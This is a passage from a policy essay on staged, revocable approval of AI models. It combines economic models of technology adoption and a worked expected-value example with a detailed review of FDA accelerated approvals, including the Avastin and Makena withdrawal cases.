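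An AI company could cite this last result to argue for lenient approval, but it would need to show that the reasoning applies to its case. The regulator lowers its standards to encourage tests that a firm would not otherwise pay for. Leading AI developers already have strong commercial reasons to build and test their models, so the argument works only if most of the benefit goes to others. Henry and colleagues also assume that test results are public, that approval can be withdrawn at no cost and that the regulator has the expertise to judge. The US interventions of 2026 did not fully meet any of these conditions.

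Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to a theory of conditional approval for AI. They assume that developers are more optimistic than society about the risks, and that the regulator cannot observe how optimistic each developer is. Making developers pay for the harm they cause would be enough if everyone agreed about the risks, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little and so releases too much. Taxing the expected harm in advance is also flawed, because the right tax depends on what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be more pessimistic to lower their tax.

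A two-stage rule solves this problem. If uncertainty is high, the regulator caps the number of users in the first period. In the second, it uses the results of the trial to approve the product or order its withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this rule achieves the best possible outcome without the regulator having to know anyone's beliefs, and they mention Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a rollout of this kind. But they judge the outcome by the regulator's estimate of the risk, so the rule doesn't correct for officials exaggerating the danger, as Anthropic said they did in June.

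### How fast to widen access

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly a whole economy should adopt a powerful technology that may turn out to have many harmful uses. They call that discovery a disaster. Until it happens, nobody knows whether it will, and every quiet year makes it less likely. When it happens, some sectors find that they cannot go back to the old technology. The damage grows in proportion to the new technology's capabilities, and society is risk-neutral, so only expected gains and losses count. Where the damage would be at least as large as the technology's output, a sector should switch only when

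α Q<sub>N</sub> − Q<sub>O</sub> > μλη × [ Q<sub>O</sub> / (ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) + (δ − α) Q<sub>N</sub> / (ρ − g<sub>N</sub>) ]

The left side is the extra output from switching today, where Q<sub>O</sub> and Q<sub>N</sub> are the quality of the old and new technologies and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. The terms in front of the brackets are the current probability that a disaster is coming (μ), the rate at which it would arrive (λ) and the chance that the sector would be stuck (η). The brackets contain the loss from being stuck, which is the lost output of the old technology plus the damage δ in excess of the new one's output. Both continue forever, growing at the rates g and discounted at the rate ρ.

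As μ falls and the new technology improves, every sector eventually reaches the threshold for adoption. If sectors differ only in the damage they could suffer, those with the least potential damage adopt it first. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up later.

In their numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, half the sectors get stuck with the technology, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. The wait is long because people learn about the risk slowly. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one has fallen only from 20% to about 8%.

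When the potential damage is large, a technology that brings faster growth should spread more slowly, because the damage also grows faster and a short delay loses little compared with the large future gains. In sectors where the potential damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth speeds up adoption.

The 40-year figure is illustrative and would change greatly with a different guess about the speed of learning. The finding about the order in which sectors adopt is more useful to a licensing agency. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early and sometimes in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on this by barring the most dangerous sectors from adopting until a set date and leaving the others free to do so. By the same logic, a regulator might license an AI model for translation and accounting long before it licensed the model's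 ability to attack computer systems.

### The arithmetic of one early approval

Suppose an AI model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Full release benefits society by 10 units a month if the model is safe and harms it by 200 units a month if it is dangerous. Immediate full release then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 units a month. Refusal has a value of 0, so a regulator that can only approve or refuse full release should refuse.

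Now suppose the regulator can first approve a two-month pilot at 5% of full exposure. The expected loss from the pilot is 2 × 0.05 × 11 = 1.1. The pilot detects a dangerous model 80% of the time and never flags a safe one. Ten months of full release follow unless the regulator revokes the approval.

| The model is | Probability | Value of the next ten months | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | +100 | +90 |
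| Dangerous, and the pilot misses it | 2% | −2,000 | −40 |
| Dangerous, and the regulator revokes the approval | 8% | 0 | 0 |

After subtracting the cost of the pilot, the plan is worth +48.9. It works because a clean pilot lowers the estimated chance of danger from 10% to about 2.2%, and full release is worthwhile below about 4.8%.

The result in the bottom row of the table depends on revocation working. If revocation fails half the time, a model known to be dangerous stays in full release in 4% of cases, which lowers the plan's expected value by 80, to −31.1. The plan breaks even at a failure rate of about 31%. Keeping failures below that rate may be hard, since Henry and colleagues report that US aviation regulators rarely ground aircraft and that poor reporting after approval makes it harder to withdraw drugs promptly. If the developer published the model's weights for the pilot, revocation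 would almost always fail, and the plan would be worth about −111.

The 31% also depends on the model going to everyone unless the regulator acts. Suppose instead that the pilot ends at a hold point, where a regulator that can't remove a dangerous model can at least keep it at 5% exposure. Ten months at that level would cause a loss of 100 instead of 2,000, and the plan would still be worth +40.9 even if the regulator never managed to revoke anything. Controlling the next expansion is a much easier way to protect society than taking away a widely used model.

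So far we have compared the pilot only with refusal, but the regulator could also wait for better laboratory tests. Suppose the model will be useful for twelve months, and six months of laboratory testing would catch 95% of dangerous models. The remaining six months of release are worth 0.9 × 60 − 0.005 × 1,200 = +48, almost as much as the pilot plan. A revocation failure rate of just 1% would make waiting the better choice. But if those six months of testing caught only half the dangerous models, a model that passed would still have a 5.3% chance of being dangerous, which is too high for release, and the pilot would be much better. Early approval is therefore justified only if a small release will reveal something important that laboratory tests will not.

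### Harm that cannot be undone

Revocation prevents future harm but does not repair past harm. In the example, a dangerous model does limited damage during the two-month pilot because few people use it. Suppose it could also do permanent damage in that time, for instance by helping one user build a weapon. If the expected permanent damage from a dangerous model exceeds 489, or about two and a half months of full-scale harm, the pilot is not worth running even if revocation always works. The worst risks could easily exceed that limit.

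When a release is irreversible, the two-stage rule of Guerreiro and colleagues reduces to a single stage in which the regulator permits products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbids the rest. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities that are possible but costly to undo and that reveal information only after they have begun. In some of these cases, the regulator should commit in advance not to reopen the decision.

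Adding up expected values may also be the wrong way to assess catastrophic risks. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that their assumption of risk neutrality matters a great deal, and that a more risk-averse society could make a different trade-off. A regulator worried about catastrophe would want more than a slightly positive expected value before approving a pilot.

### Harm that appears only at scale

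Some harms appear only when many people use a model. A few hundred users of a persuasive chatbot will not distort an election, and a few hundred vetted organisations may not include a single criminal. Suppose the harm in the example appears only at half of full exposure or more. The pilot then earns 1 and reveals no harm, so the regulator approves the expansion. The ten months of full release that follow lose 110 in expectation, which makes the whole plan worth −109.

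An intermediate stage would help. If the regulator adds a month at half exposure and catches a dangerous model during that month 80% of the time, the plan is worth +40.5 even with one month less of full release, provided that revocation works. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) give this idea a general basis. They assume that a firm learns privately both by scaling up and by letting time pass, and show that a cap on the rate of growth, which the regulator adjusts along the way, gives the best worst-case guarantee to a regulator that does not know how the firm learns.

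Taxes and subsidies do not offer this protection. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), found that without a hard limit, a developer can continue development in response to a series of weakly encouraging signs while the potential losses to society grow without bound.

### Learning that needs wide use

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for patience assumes that society learns about the harm at the same speed however few people use the technology. Gans (2024) objects to this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of people who use the technology. If society can reverse adoption, the best choice is either full adoption or none. Even a planner who expects a loss in the first period may choose full adoption, because it reveals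 whether the technology is harmful, and the expected gain in the second period can outweigh the loss.

In the example, if only full exposure could reveal the danger, the loss from the two-month pilot would be 22 instead of 1.1. The plan would still be worth +28, but it would break even at a revocation failure rate of 17.5% instead of 31%. Revocation would probably also fail more often, since the regulator would be taking the model away from everyone.

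Gans finds that if society cannot reverse adoption, a partial release can be best, because a tiny release reveals almost nothing, and what a full release reveals comes too late to protect anyone. If the outlook is bad enough, it is best not to release at all.

Gans reaches different conclusions from Acemoglu and Lensman, but all three accept that irreversibility favours caution. They differ mainly on how much use it takes to learn, a factual question that Fisher and Hanemann raised in 1985. The answer will vary with the danger. A laboratory can measure whether a model finds software flaws, but it is harder to show there how a million people will come to depend on a model.

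### Rivals who do not wait

All of this assumes that nothing changes while the regulator waits. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, who model a race to build AI that matches people at most mental work. As more firms enter, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed and a smaller share to safety. Firms may keep racing even when they expect the outcome to be bad, since a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part. But if one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. A licence could provide that commitment if it applied to every serious competitor, but one that bound only some of them might give the lead to the rest.

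Competition favours early approval only when the harm from a rival's model reaches a country more easily than the benefit does, for example when foreign criminals can use the model to attack the country's hospitals but its own companies are not allowed to buy it. Developers often say that a regulator achieves nothing by delaying a model if a competitor will soon release a similar one. But if the rival's model would supply half of the benefit and half of the harm anyway, every number in the example is halved and every decision stays the same.

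A rival's release also produces evidence, because the regulator can watch what happens to the rival's users without approving anything itself. This is the independent learning that Arrow and Fisher assumed, and it makes waiting more attractive.

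## How does the FDA approve drugs before their benefit is proven?

The worked example assumed that a short pilot catches 80% of dangerous models. Nobody has a figure like that for AI, but medicine has a long record of early decisions and their outcomes. Since 1992, the FDA has used a process called accelerated approval to approve more than 300 uses of drugs on early evidence, requiring the companies to confirm the benefit afterwards. About one new drug in ten has been approved this way, according to AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* (2025).

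### A rule written for AIDS

People with AIDS in the 1980s often died before researchers could finish a trial of a new drug. HIV destroys immune cells called CD4 cells, so a blood test could show whether a drug was raising a patient's CD4 count long before anyone could tell whether the patient would live longer. In April 1992 the FDA proposed a rule letting it approve drugs based on such early measures, and made the rule final in December. A timeline from the National Academies describes the proposal as "NOT conditional approval" and adds that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, should pay for the drugs.

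In law, an accelerated approval is a full approval with no expiry date. Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022) stress in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* that the FDA applies its usual standard of evidence. The company must show convincingly that the drug changes the early measure, but it remains uncertain whether that change will help patients. The company must also carry out a later study and can lose the approval if that study fails, so the approval is effectively conditional.

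Congress wrote accelerated approval into law in 1997 and again in 2012. Its main use has moved from HIV to cancer. Infectious diseases accounted for 65% of these approvals in the first ten years, and cancer accounted for 83% between 2012 and 2021.

### From application to final decision

Padcev and Keytruda, two cancer drugs that doctors can give together, went through the whole procedure in under 14 months. Padcev is an antibody that carries a poison into tumour cells, and Keytruda helps the immune system attack them.

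To qualify for accelerated approval, a drug must treat a serious or life-threatening disease and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. In October 2022, the makers of Padcev and Keytruda applied for approval to treat advanced urothelial cancer, which usually starts in the bladder, in patients who could not take the standard chemotherapy drug, cisplatin.

The company must then show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, the quick measure used in place of the outcome that matters. In its 1992 rule, the FDA required the endpoint to be "reasonably likely" to predict benefit and said that biological activity alone was not enough. The supporting evidence could be epidemiological (patients with better values live longer), therapeutic (earlier drugs that improved the measure also helped patients) or pathophysiological (the measure is part of how the disease causes damage). The FDA acknowledged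 that the decision was "inevitably a matter of judgment".

For Padcev and Keytruda, the surrogate was the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount or disappear. It was 68% among 121 patients. Tumours rarely shrink that much without treatment, so researchers can measure a response rate in a small trial with no comparison group. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA later converted. Of these, 86 were originally based on a response rate, and 70 relied on a trial with only one group of patients. The median trial had 143 patients.

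A surrogate can mislead even when researchers measure it perfectly. A tumour may shrink and soon grow back, or the drug's side effects may shorten as many lives as shrinking the tumour prolongs. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) describes the link between the usual cancer surrogates and survival or quality of life as weak to moderate.

The FDA granted the accelerated approval on April 3, 2023, five months after the application. At this point, the agency and the company normally agree on dates for the confirmatory study, including its completion and the final report. The FDA puts the dates in the approval letter and can revise them, for instance if too few patients enrol. It also publishes the study's progress.

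The confirmatory trial for Padcev and Keytruda had already begun in 2020. It compared the combination with chemotherapy in 886 patients, and median survival was 31.5 months with the combination and 16.1 months with chemotherapy. The FDA converted the approval to a regular one on December 15, 2023 (FDA, *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint*, 2025). It also extended the approval to patients who could take cisplatin. The early approval had given the original group of patients the treatment about eight months sooner.

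If the trial fails or the company delays it unreasonably, the FDA may ask the company to withdraw the drug. Most companies agree. If a company refuses, as the makers of Avastin and Makena did, the FDA can start formal proceedings. Trodelvy, another drug for urothelial cancer, received accelerated approval in April 2021. In the later trial, patients on Trodelvy did not live significantly longer than patients on chemotherapy, and that approval ended in November 2024, according to the FDA's *Withdrawn* list. Trodelvy is still sold for breast cancer because the FDA approves a drug for an indication, meaning a particular use in a particular group of patients. Most of the statistics below count indications, so one drug can appear several times.

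*Accelerated Development/Review*, an FDA explanation of the 1992 rule, states that the rule also covers drugs that are safe only if the FDA restricts their distribution or use. The US arrangements for AI models in 2026 resemble this part of the rule more than the part about surrogates.

### How the approvals turned out

*30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, by Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that supports the programme, counts 344 accelerated approvals between June 1992 and December 2024. The FDA had converted 189 of them (55%) to traditional approval, 45 (13%) had been withdrawn and 110 (32%) were still pending. The only count that runs to December 2025, Precision AQ's conference poster *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, leaves out vaccines and some other products. Of its 291 approvals, 60% had been converted, 14% had been withdrawn and 26% were pending.

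These totals mix approvals from the 1990s with approvals a few months old. Beakes-Read and colleagues separate them by decade, as of December 2021:

| Year of approval | Total | Converted | Withdrawn | Pending | Median years to conversion | Median years to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | 52 | 44 | 6 | 2 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| 2002–2011 | 59 | 44 | 12 | 3 | 4.1 | 9.7 |
| 2012–2021 | 167 | 51 | 14 | 102 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
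| All | 278 | 139 | 32 | 107 | 3.2 | – |

The first two decades of accelerated approvals are a better guide to how they usually end. Of those 111 approvals, 88 (79%) were converted to regular approval, 18 (16%) were withdrawn and five were still pending at least ten years later.

The last two columns overstate how much faster the FDA has become. Beakes-Read and colleagues credit the agency with faster withdrawals, but a drug approved in 2015 could not have taken ten years to leave the market by 2021, and the slow cases from the last decade are among the 102 still pending. The medians for that decade will rise as those cases finish.

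Tibau and colleagues followed all 166 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 (61%) to regular approval after a median of 3.1 years, 30 (18%) had been withdrawn after a median of 3.8 years, and 34 (20%) were still pending. Conversion took a median of 2.2 years when the confirmatory trial showed longer survival and 3.7 years when it did not. Tibau and colleagues advise patients and doctors to treat a late confirmatory trial as a warning sign.

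### What happened to patients on the cancer drugs

Conversion to regular approval shows that the FDA was satisfied, but researchers have to check the trials to find out whether patients lived longer or felt better. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) did this in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, using FDA records, the public trial registry, company announcements and journal articles. They found 129 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 2013 and mid-2023, but their main analysis covered only the 46 from 2013 to 2017, because these had more than five years of follow-up. They counted a benefit if a confirmatory trial showed longer overall survival or better quality of life.

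The table combines their results with the breakdown of the converted drugs that Hayes (2024), in *Study*, reported:

| Outcome by mid-2023 | Indications |
|---|---|
| Converted, with longer survival and better quality of life | 7 |
| Converted, with longer survival only | 7 |
| Converted, with better quality of life only | 6 |
| Converted, with neither | 9 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Still pending, after a median of 6.3 years | 7 |
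| Total | 46 |

Only 20 of the 46 drugs (43%) had shown a benefit, although the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to full approval. Seven drugs still had trials pending. Without them, the share that showed a benefit is 20 of 39 (51%), and if all seven trials succeeded, it would be 27 of 46 (59%).

In the other 19 settled cases, which are more troubling, the drug had not been shown to lengthen survival or improve quality of life. Ten of these approvals were withdrawn, but the FDA converted the other nine to regular approval.

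Liu and colleagues also found that, over the decade, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, while the time to conversion rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. According to AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), the study could understate the drugs' benefits, because larger or longer trials might still reveal some, or overstate them, because some of the improvements it counted may be too small for patients to notice.

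### Why conversion is not proof of benefit

The FDA can convert an approval when the confirmatory trial succeeds on its main measure, which is often another surrogate. Liu and colleagues examined all 48 conversions among their 129 indications. The FDA based 19 of them on overall survival and 21 on progression-free survival, which is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Seven, all after 2020, were based on tumour response, the kind of evidence that usually supports the first approval. The remaining conversion followed a failed trial.

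The confirmatory trials that the FDA requires often use a surrogate as their main measure, and success on a surrogate does not show whether patients live longer. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* covers 38 drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2017. For 23 of them (61%), every confirmatory trial had a surrogate as its main measure.

The confirmatory trial may also involve different patients. In 30 of the 48 conversions to regular approval, the indication changed, often to an earlier stage of treatment. The results may not apply to the sicker patients who received the drug first.

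A drug without a proven survival benefit may still work. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which makes the difference in survival look smaller, and many trials are too short or too small to detect a difference. Slower tumour growth can also spare patients symptoms. Tibau and colleagues studied 102 converted indications and found that only 34 had shown longer survival. But they rated the confirmatory trials on a European scale that accounts for survival, side effects and quality of life, and 75 of the 98 trials they could rate showed an intermediate or high benefit.

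Weak endpoints are also common outside the accelerated route. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of 385 adult cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2025. Most were regular approvals for wider uses, based on surrogate endpoints. A drug converted from accelerated to regular approval therefore has roughly the same status as many other cancer drugs, which does not guarantee that it helps patients live longer.

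Edward Cliff, senior author of the 2024 cancer study, said the FDA "relinquishes significant leverage" when it converts an accelerated approval to a regular one, because it becomes harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug. A regulator that wants to know the final outcome should therefore name it in the original terms and keep the approval conditional until a study has measured it.

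### Drugs for other diseases

Liu and colleagues published a similar study of non-cancer products in 2025, which AJMC summarises. They found 50 accelerated approvals between 2013 and 2024, including 12 vaccines, 11 drugs for neurological diseases and 10 for non-cancerous blood diseases. These approvals relied on 22 different surrogate or intermediate measures, whereas cancer has a few standard surrogates.

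Of the 50 accelerated approvals, the FDA had converted 19 (38%) to regular approval, three (6%) were withdrawn and 28 (56%) were still pending. The settled cases had taken a median of 3.3 years. The pending drugs had been on the market for a median of 3.7 years, but they were not necessarily late, because companies typically had 4.6 years to submit their confirmatory trials.

Of the 19 conversions, nine relied on a clinical outcome and ten on a surrogate. For seven products, the confirmatory trial used the same endpoint as the original trial. Repeating a measurement can show that the first result was not due to chance, but it cannot test whether the surrogate predicts patient outcomes, which was the original uncertainty.

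*US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*, an older study with longer follow-up, covers 57 indications from 1992 to 2018. About three-quarters of them converted to regular approval. The study estimates that the programme brought these drugs to patients about 4.5 years sooner. One drug left the market for lack of proven efficacy, more than 11 years after its approval.

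### Are the failures a fair price for speed?

Beakes-Read and colleagues, who work for the drug maker Amgen, call drugs that fail after early approval "an expected trade-off" of faster access. Their reasoning is sound, though incomplete. If every early approval turned out well, the FDA would probably be demanding too much evidence and withholding good drugs from dying patients.

They also write that the programme confirms clinical benefit in the vast majority of cases. Of the 171 approvals settled by the end of 2021, 139 (81%) had converted. But their claim counts every conversion as a confirmed benefit, and the cancer study shows that some were not.

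Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many patients received the good drugs early, how much they gained, and how much other patients lost by taking the drugs that didn't work. Even an accurate success rate doesn't measure these things. Naci and colleagues tried to estimate the trade-off for Medicare. They combined trial results with insurance data on 90 cancer indications approved from 2012 to 2020, and compared early access with waiting for the confirmatory trial.

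About 179,000 Medicare patients received the drugs early and gained an estimated 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022. That averages about five months each, but three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the gain, and 41 of the 90 indications produced none. About 45% of the patients took a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit, and 17% took one for a use that was later withdrawn.

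Early access added $20.1 billion to Medicare's spending, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. The cost per year of life ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. US analysts commonly use a limit of $100,000 to $150,000 for a year in good health.

Other researchers are more positive. Naci and colleagues mention an industry-sponsored study that estimated a nationwide gain of 263,000 years of life but left out 47% of the eligible indications. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the drugs it studied had better outcomes in ordinary practice than existing treatments. All but one of its authors work for the drug maker Genentech. Patients who get a new drug may also be healthier or have better doctors than those who do not, and without random assignment,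 these differences can look like an effect of the drug.

The Medicare estimate gives the defenders some support, because a few large successes can justify a programme with many disappointments if nobody could have picked the successes in advance. But the estimate leaves out improvements in quality of life, which count in the programme's favour, and the side effects of drugs that did not work, which count against it. It also cannot show whether a slightly stricter FDA would have approved the successes and rejected more of the failures.

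The successes also did not depend on leaving the other drugs on the market unproven for years. When Naci and colleagues limited early access in their analysis to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per year of life fell to about $179,000. In the cancer data of Tibau and colleagues, conversion took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already under way at approval and 5.6 years if it was not. Companies may start trials early for the drugs they trust most, so the early start probably does not explain the whole difference. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to require companies to start the confirmatory trial before approval.

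## Why did required drug trials go unfinished and withdrawals take years?

Congress let the FDA demand that confirmatory trials start earlier because many companies had promised these trials and then not finished them on time. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a September 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers the 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's main drug centre granted from 1992 to 2021. Of these, 104 still had unfinished trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four of the 35 had trials more than five years late, and the most delayed was almost twelve years late.

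The one-in-three figure understates how often confirmatory trials run late, because many of the unfinished trials were not due yet. *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway* (Craven, 2022) notes that the FDA had granted 70 of the 278 approvals in 2020 and 2021 alone. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome studied approvals from 2012 to 2021 and found that about half of the confirmatory studies had missed the agreed date, according to RAPS.

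### Why nobody was in a hurry

A company that already sells a drug has little to gain from the confirmatory trial, since success only makes the approval more secure and failure may mean losing the product. Either way, each year of delay is another year of sales. In a passage Craven quotes, the inspector general's report says companies "may have little incentive to complete trials promptly" once the drug is on the market.

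Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer Americans, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs behind the 35 late approvals. That averages about $250 million per drug per year, before counting private insurers. This spending shows how much a company could lose by finishing a trial early and getting a bad result. It is not a measure of waste, because some of it came before the deadlines passed and some of the drugs may well work. Gregg Gonsalves, an epidemiologist and veteran AIDS activist, told WNYC's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track* that companies were "tapping the brakes" on studies while "pressing the accelerator" on price.

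Patients also have a reason to stay out of randomised trials. If they can get the new drug from a doctor, they don't need to risk being given a placebo or the older treatment. At the FDA's hearing on Makena, a drug against premature birth, the patient representative said she "would find a way to get it" if a trial offered her a random assignment while the drug was on sale.

Folotyn, a drug for a rare lymphoma, shows how these problems build on each other. The FDA approved it in 2009 with no confirmatory trial running. Doctors began using it routinely, which made it harder to recruit patients for a trial. The company had not settled on a dose for the drug combination it was supposed to test, and in 2019 the drug passed to another manufacturer. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that the replacement trial should finish in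 2030, 21 years after approval. This could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith. According to Medical Economics, the inspector general's report also lists changes in standard care and in drug ownership among the common causes of delay.

A company that missed a deadline faced little penalty. The FDA could require "due diligence", which it interpreted as running the trial promptly, and for cancer drugs it considered two to four years after approval a suitable target, according to Friends of Cancer Research. But its main sanction was to withdraw the drug, which would punish patients for the company's delay. FDA officials told the inspector general that withdrawal was "lengthy and contentious". Deshmukh and colleagues concluded that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays", as quoted by HCPLive.

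Most companies give up an approval when the FDA asks. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count only three that appealed: the makers of Avastin, Makena and the myeloma drug Pepaxto. The Avastin and Makena cases show what a contested withdrawal involved before the 2022 reform.

### Avastin: when is a trial a failure?

Avastin blocks the growth of the blood vessels that feed tumours. It was already on sale for other cancers when Genentech asked to sell it for breast cancer that had spread. In the main trial, adding Avastin to chemotherapy delayed the growth of the cancer by a median of 5.5 months, but patients did not live significantly longer. The FDA's outside advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval. The agency approved it anyway on February 22, 2008, on condition that two trials already under way confirmed the result.

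Genentech delivered those results quickly, 21 months later. Both trials again found that the drug delayed tumour growth, but by much less: 0.9 months in one trial, and 1.2 or 2.9 months in the other, depending on the chemotherapy. Neither showed longer survival. Pazdur (2010), the head of the FDA's cancer drug office, argues for withdrawal in the memo *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* and suggests why the results differed. The researchers had stopped the original trial early, after 65% of the expected events, and an early estimate can be a "random high". Any early approval carries this risk, because a regulator that acts on striking first results will tend to pick ones exaggerated by chance.

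Pazdur thought the smaller effect no longer justified the risks. Avastin can cause severe bleeding, heart attacks and holes in the gut, and between 0.8% and 1.2% of patients in the breast cancer trials died from its effects.

Yet Genentech had some grounds to say its trials had succeeded, since both found a statistically significant delay in tumour growth. Pazdur wrote that the approval had depended on either longer survival or a delay "of a similar magnitude" to the one in the original trial, but his memo gives no figure for how similar. The FDA also had not agreed to tumour growth as the main measure before the trials began. The two sides were still arguing about what counted as failure after the results came in.

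Under the law, the FDA "may" withdraw a drug whose trial fails but does not have to, so Genentech could also argue for keeping the approval while it ran another study. According to the hearing notice in the Federal Register (2011), lawyers for the company and for the FDA's drug centre could not agree on how to word the questions for the hearing.

Patients and doctors also resisted withdrawal. Medical Xpress (2011) reports that Roche lobbied the FDA and Congress for a hearing, which was contentious. Many patients and families told the agency that Avastin had helped them. Pazdur did not dismiss this, but pointed out that patients took Avastin with chemotherapy, so nobody could tell from one person's recovery which drug had helped. The advisers at the hearing voted 6 to 0 for withdrawal. Weeks later, a panel from leading cancer centres still backed the drug for breast cancer, according to *FDA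 Removes Breast Cancer Indication From Avastin* (2011).

The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, revoked Avastin's approval for breast cancer on November 18, 2011 (Karst, 2011, *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*). The approval had stayed in force throughout the dispute. Doctors could still prescribe the drug for breast cancer afterwards because it remained on sale for other tumours, and officials said Medicare would keep paying for the treatment, which cost about $88,000 a year (California Healthline, *FDA Withdraws Approval of Avastin for Breast Cancer*).

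The FDA could have acted sooner. It had the results for 13 months before it formally proposed withdrawal, longer than the 11 months the appeal took. It spent eight of those 13 months waiting for its advisers to meet and vote, which they did 12 to 1 against the drug. Genentech could have given up the breast cancer use at any point, but it had a legal right to a hearing and an arguable case, and it could keep selling the drug for that use in the meantime.

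### Makena: two years to reach a hearing

Makena is a synthetic hormone for women who have already had one premature birth. In the first trial, fewer of the women who took it gave birth before 37 weeks. The trial was not designed to show whether their babies were healthier, so when the FDA approved Makena on February 3, 2011, it required a second trial to find out. That trial enrolled nearly four times as many women. Its results, reported in 2019, showed no improvement in the babies' health and no reduction in early births.

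| Step | Avastin for breast cancer | Makena |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | February 22, 2008 | February 3, 2011 |
| Results of the required trials | November 16, 2009 | 2019 |
| FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal | December 16, 2010 | October 5, 2020 |
| FDA grants a hearing | February 23, 2011 | August 18, 2021 |
| Hearing | June 28–29, 2011 | October 17–19, 2022 |
| Final decision | November 18, 2011 | April 6, 2023 |
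| From proposal to decision | 11 months | 30 months |

The parties waited two years for the three-day Makena hearing. Witten (2023) explains the procedure in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*. The drug centre and the company act as opposing parties, outside advisers attend, and the commissioner's office decides. The regulation gave the company 15 days to request a hearing and another 30 to submit its evidence, though the company got an extension. Witten's summary mentions no deadline for the agency, which took ten months to grant the request. The acting commissioner had recused herself because of her earlier work on the drug and handed the case to the chief scientist. Disputes over documents, the choice of advisers and the wording of their questions took up the next 14 months.

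Covis, which had bought Makena's maker after the proposal, accepted that the trial had not confirmed a benefit. But it argued that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk, most of them outside the United States, and proposed to keep selling Makena to a high-risk group while it ran a new study. It had found one such group, of 87 women, by going back through the failed trial's data, but searching enough subgroups will usually turn up one in which a useless drug seems to work. The company also claimed that women with a worse birth history benefited more. The FDA's drug centre applied the same analysis to the first trial and could not reproduce that result.

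Medical societies and groups representing minority communities sided with Covis in wanting to keep Makena, the only approved treatment for a condition that disproportionately affects Black women. Some feared that if it was withdrawn, pharmacies would mix their own versions under looser rules. One adviser, Dr. Ellenberg, answered, "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work." The advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving it on the market during another study, but disagreed about whether removing it would help that study. Several thought women would be more willing to enrol, while one expected recruitment to become extraordinarily difficult because removal would put women off the drug altogether.

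After that vote Covis agreed to withdraw Makena, but asked for 21 more weeks, according to Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*. The FDA refused, and its decision of April 6, 2023 took effect the same day. Fortune (2023) calls it the first time the agency had formally forced a drug with this kind of approval off the market. (Avastin lost only one of its uses.)

Covis and its predecessor could have stopped selling Makena in 2019. The FDA's drug centre could also have proposed withdrawal that year, but its advisers were divided, which gave it weak grounds for taking away the only treatment. Citeline's *FDA Requests Withdrawal Of Makena And Generics* reports that the advisers had split almost a year before the centre made its proposal. The FDA itself controlled the slowest part of the process. If the commissioner's office had worked as fast as it did in the Avastin case, it would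 have finished in September 2021, 19 months earlier than it did.

### Elevidys: a request the company could refuse

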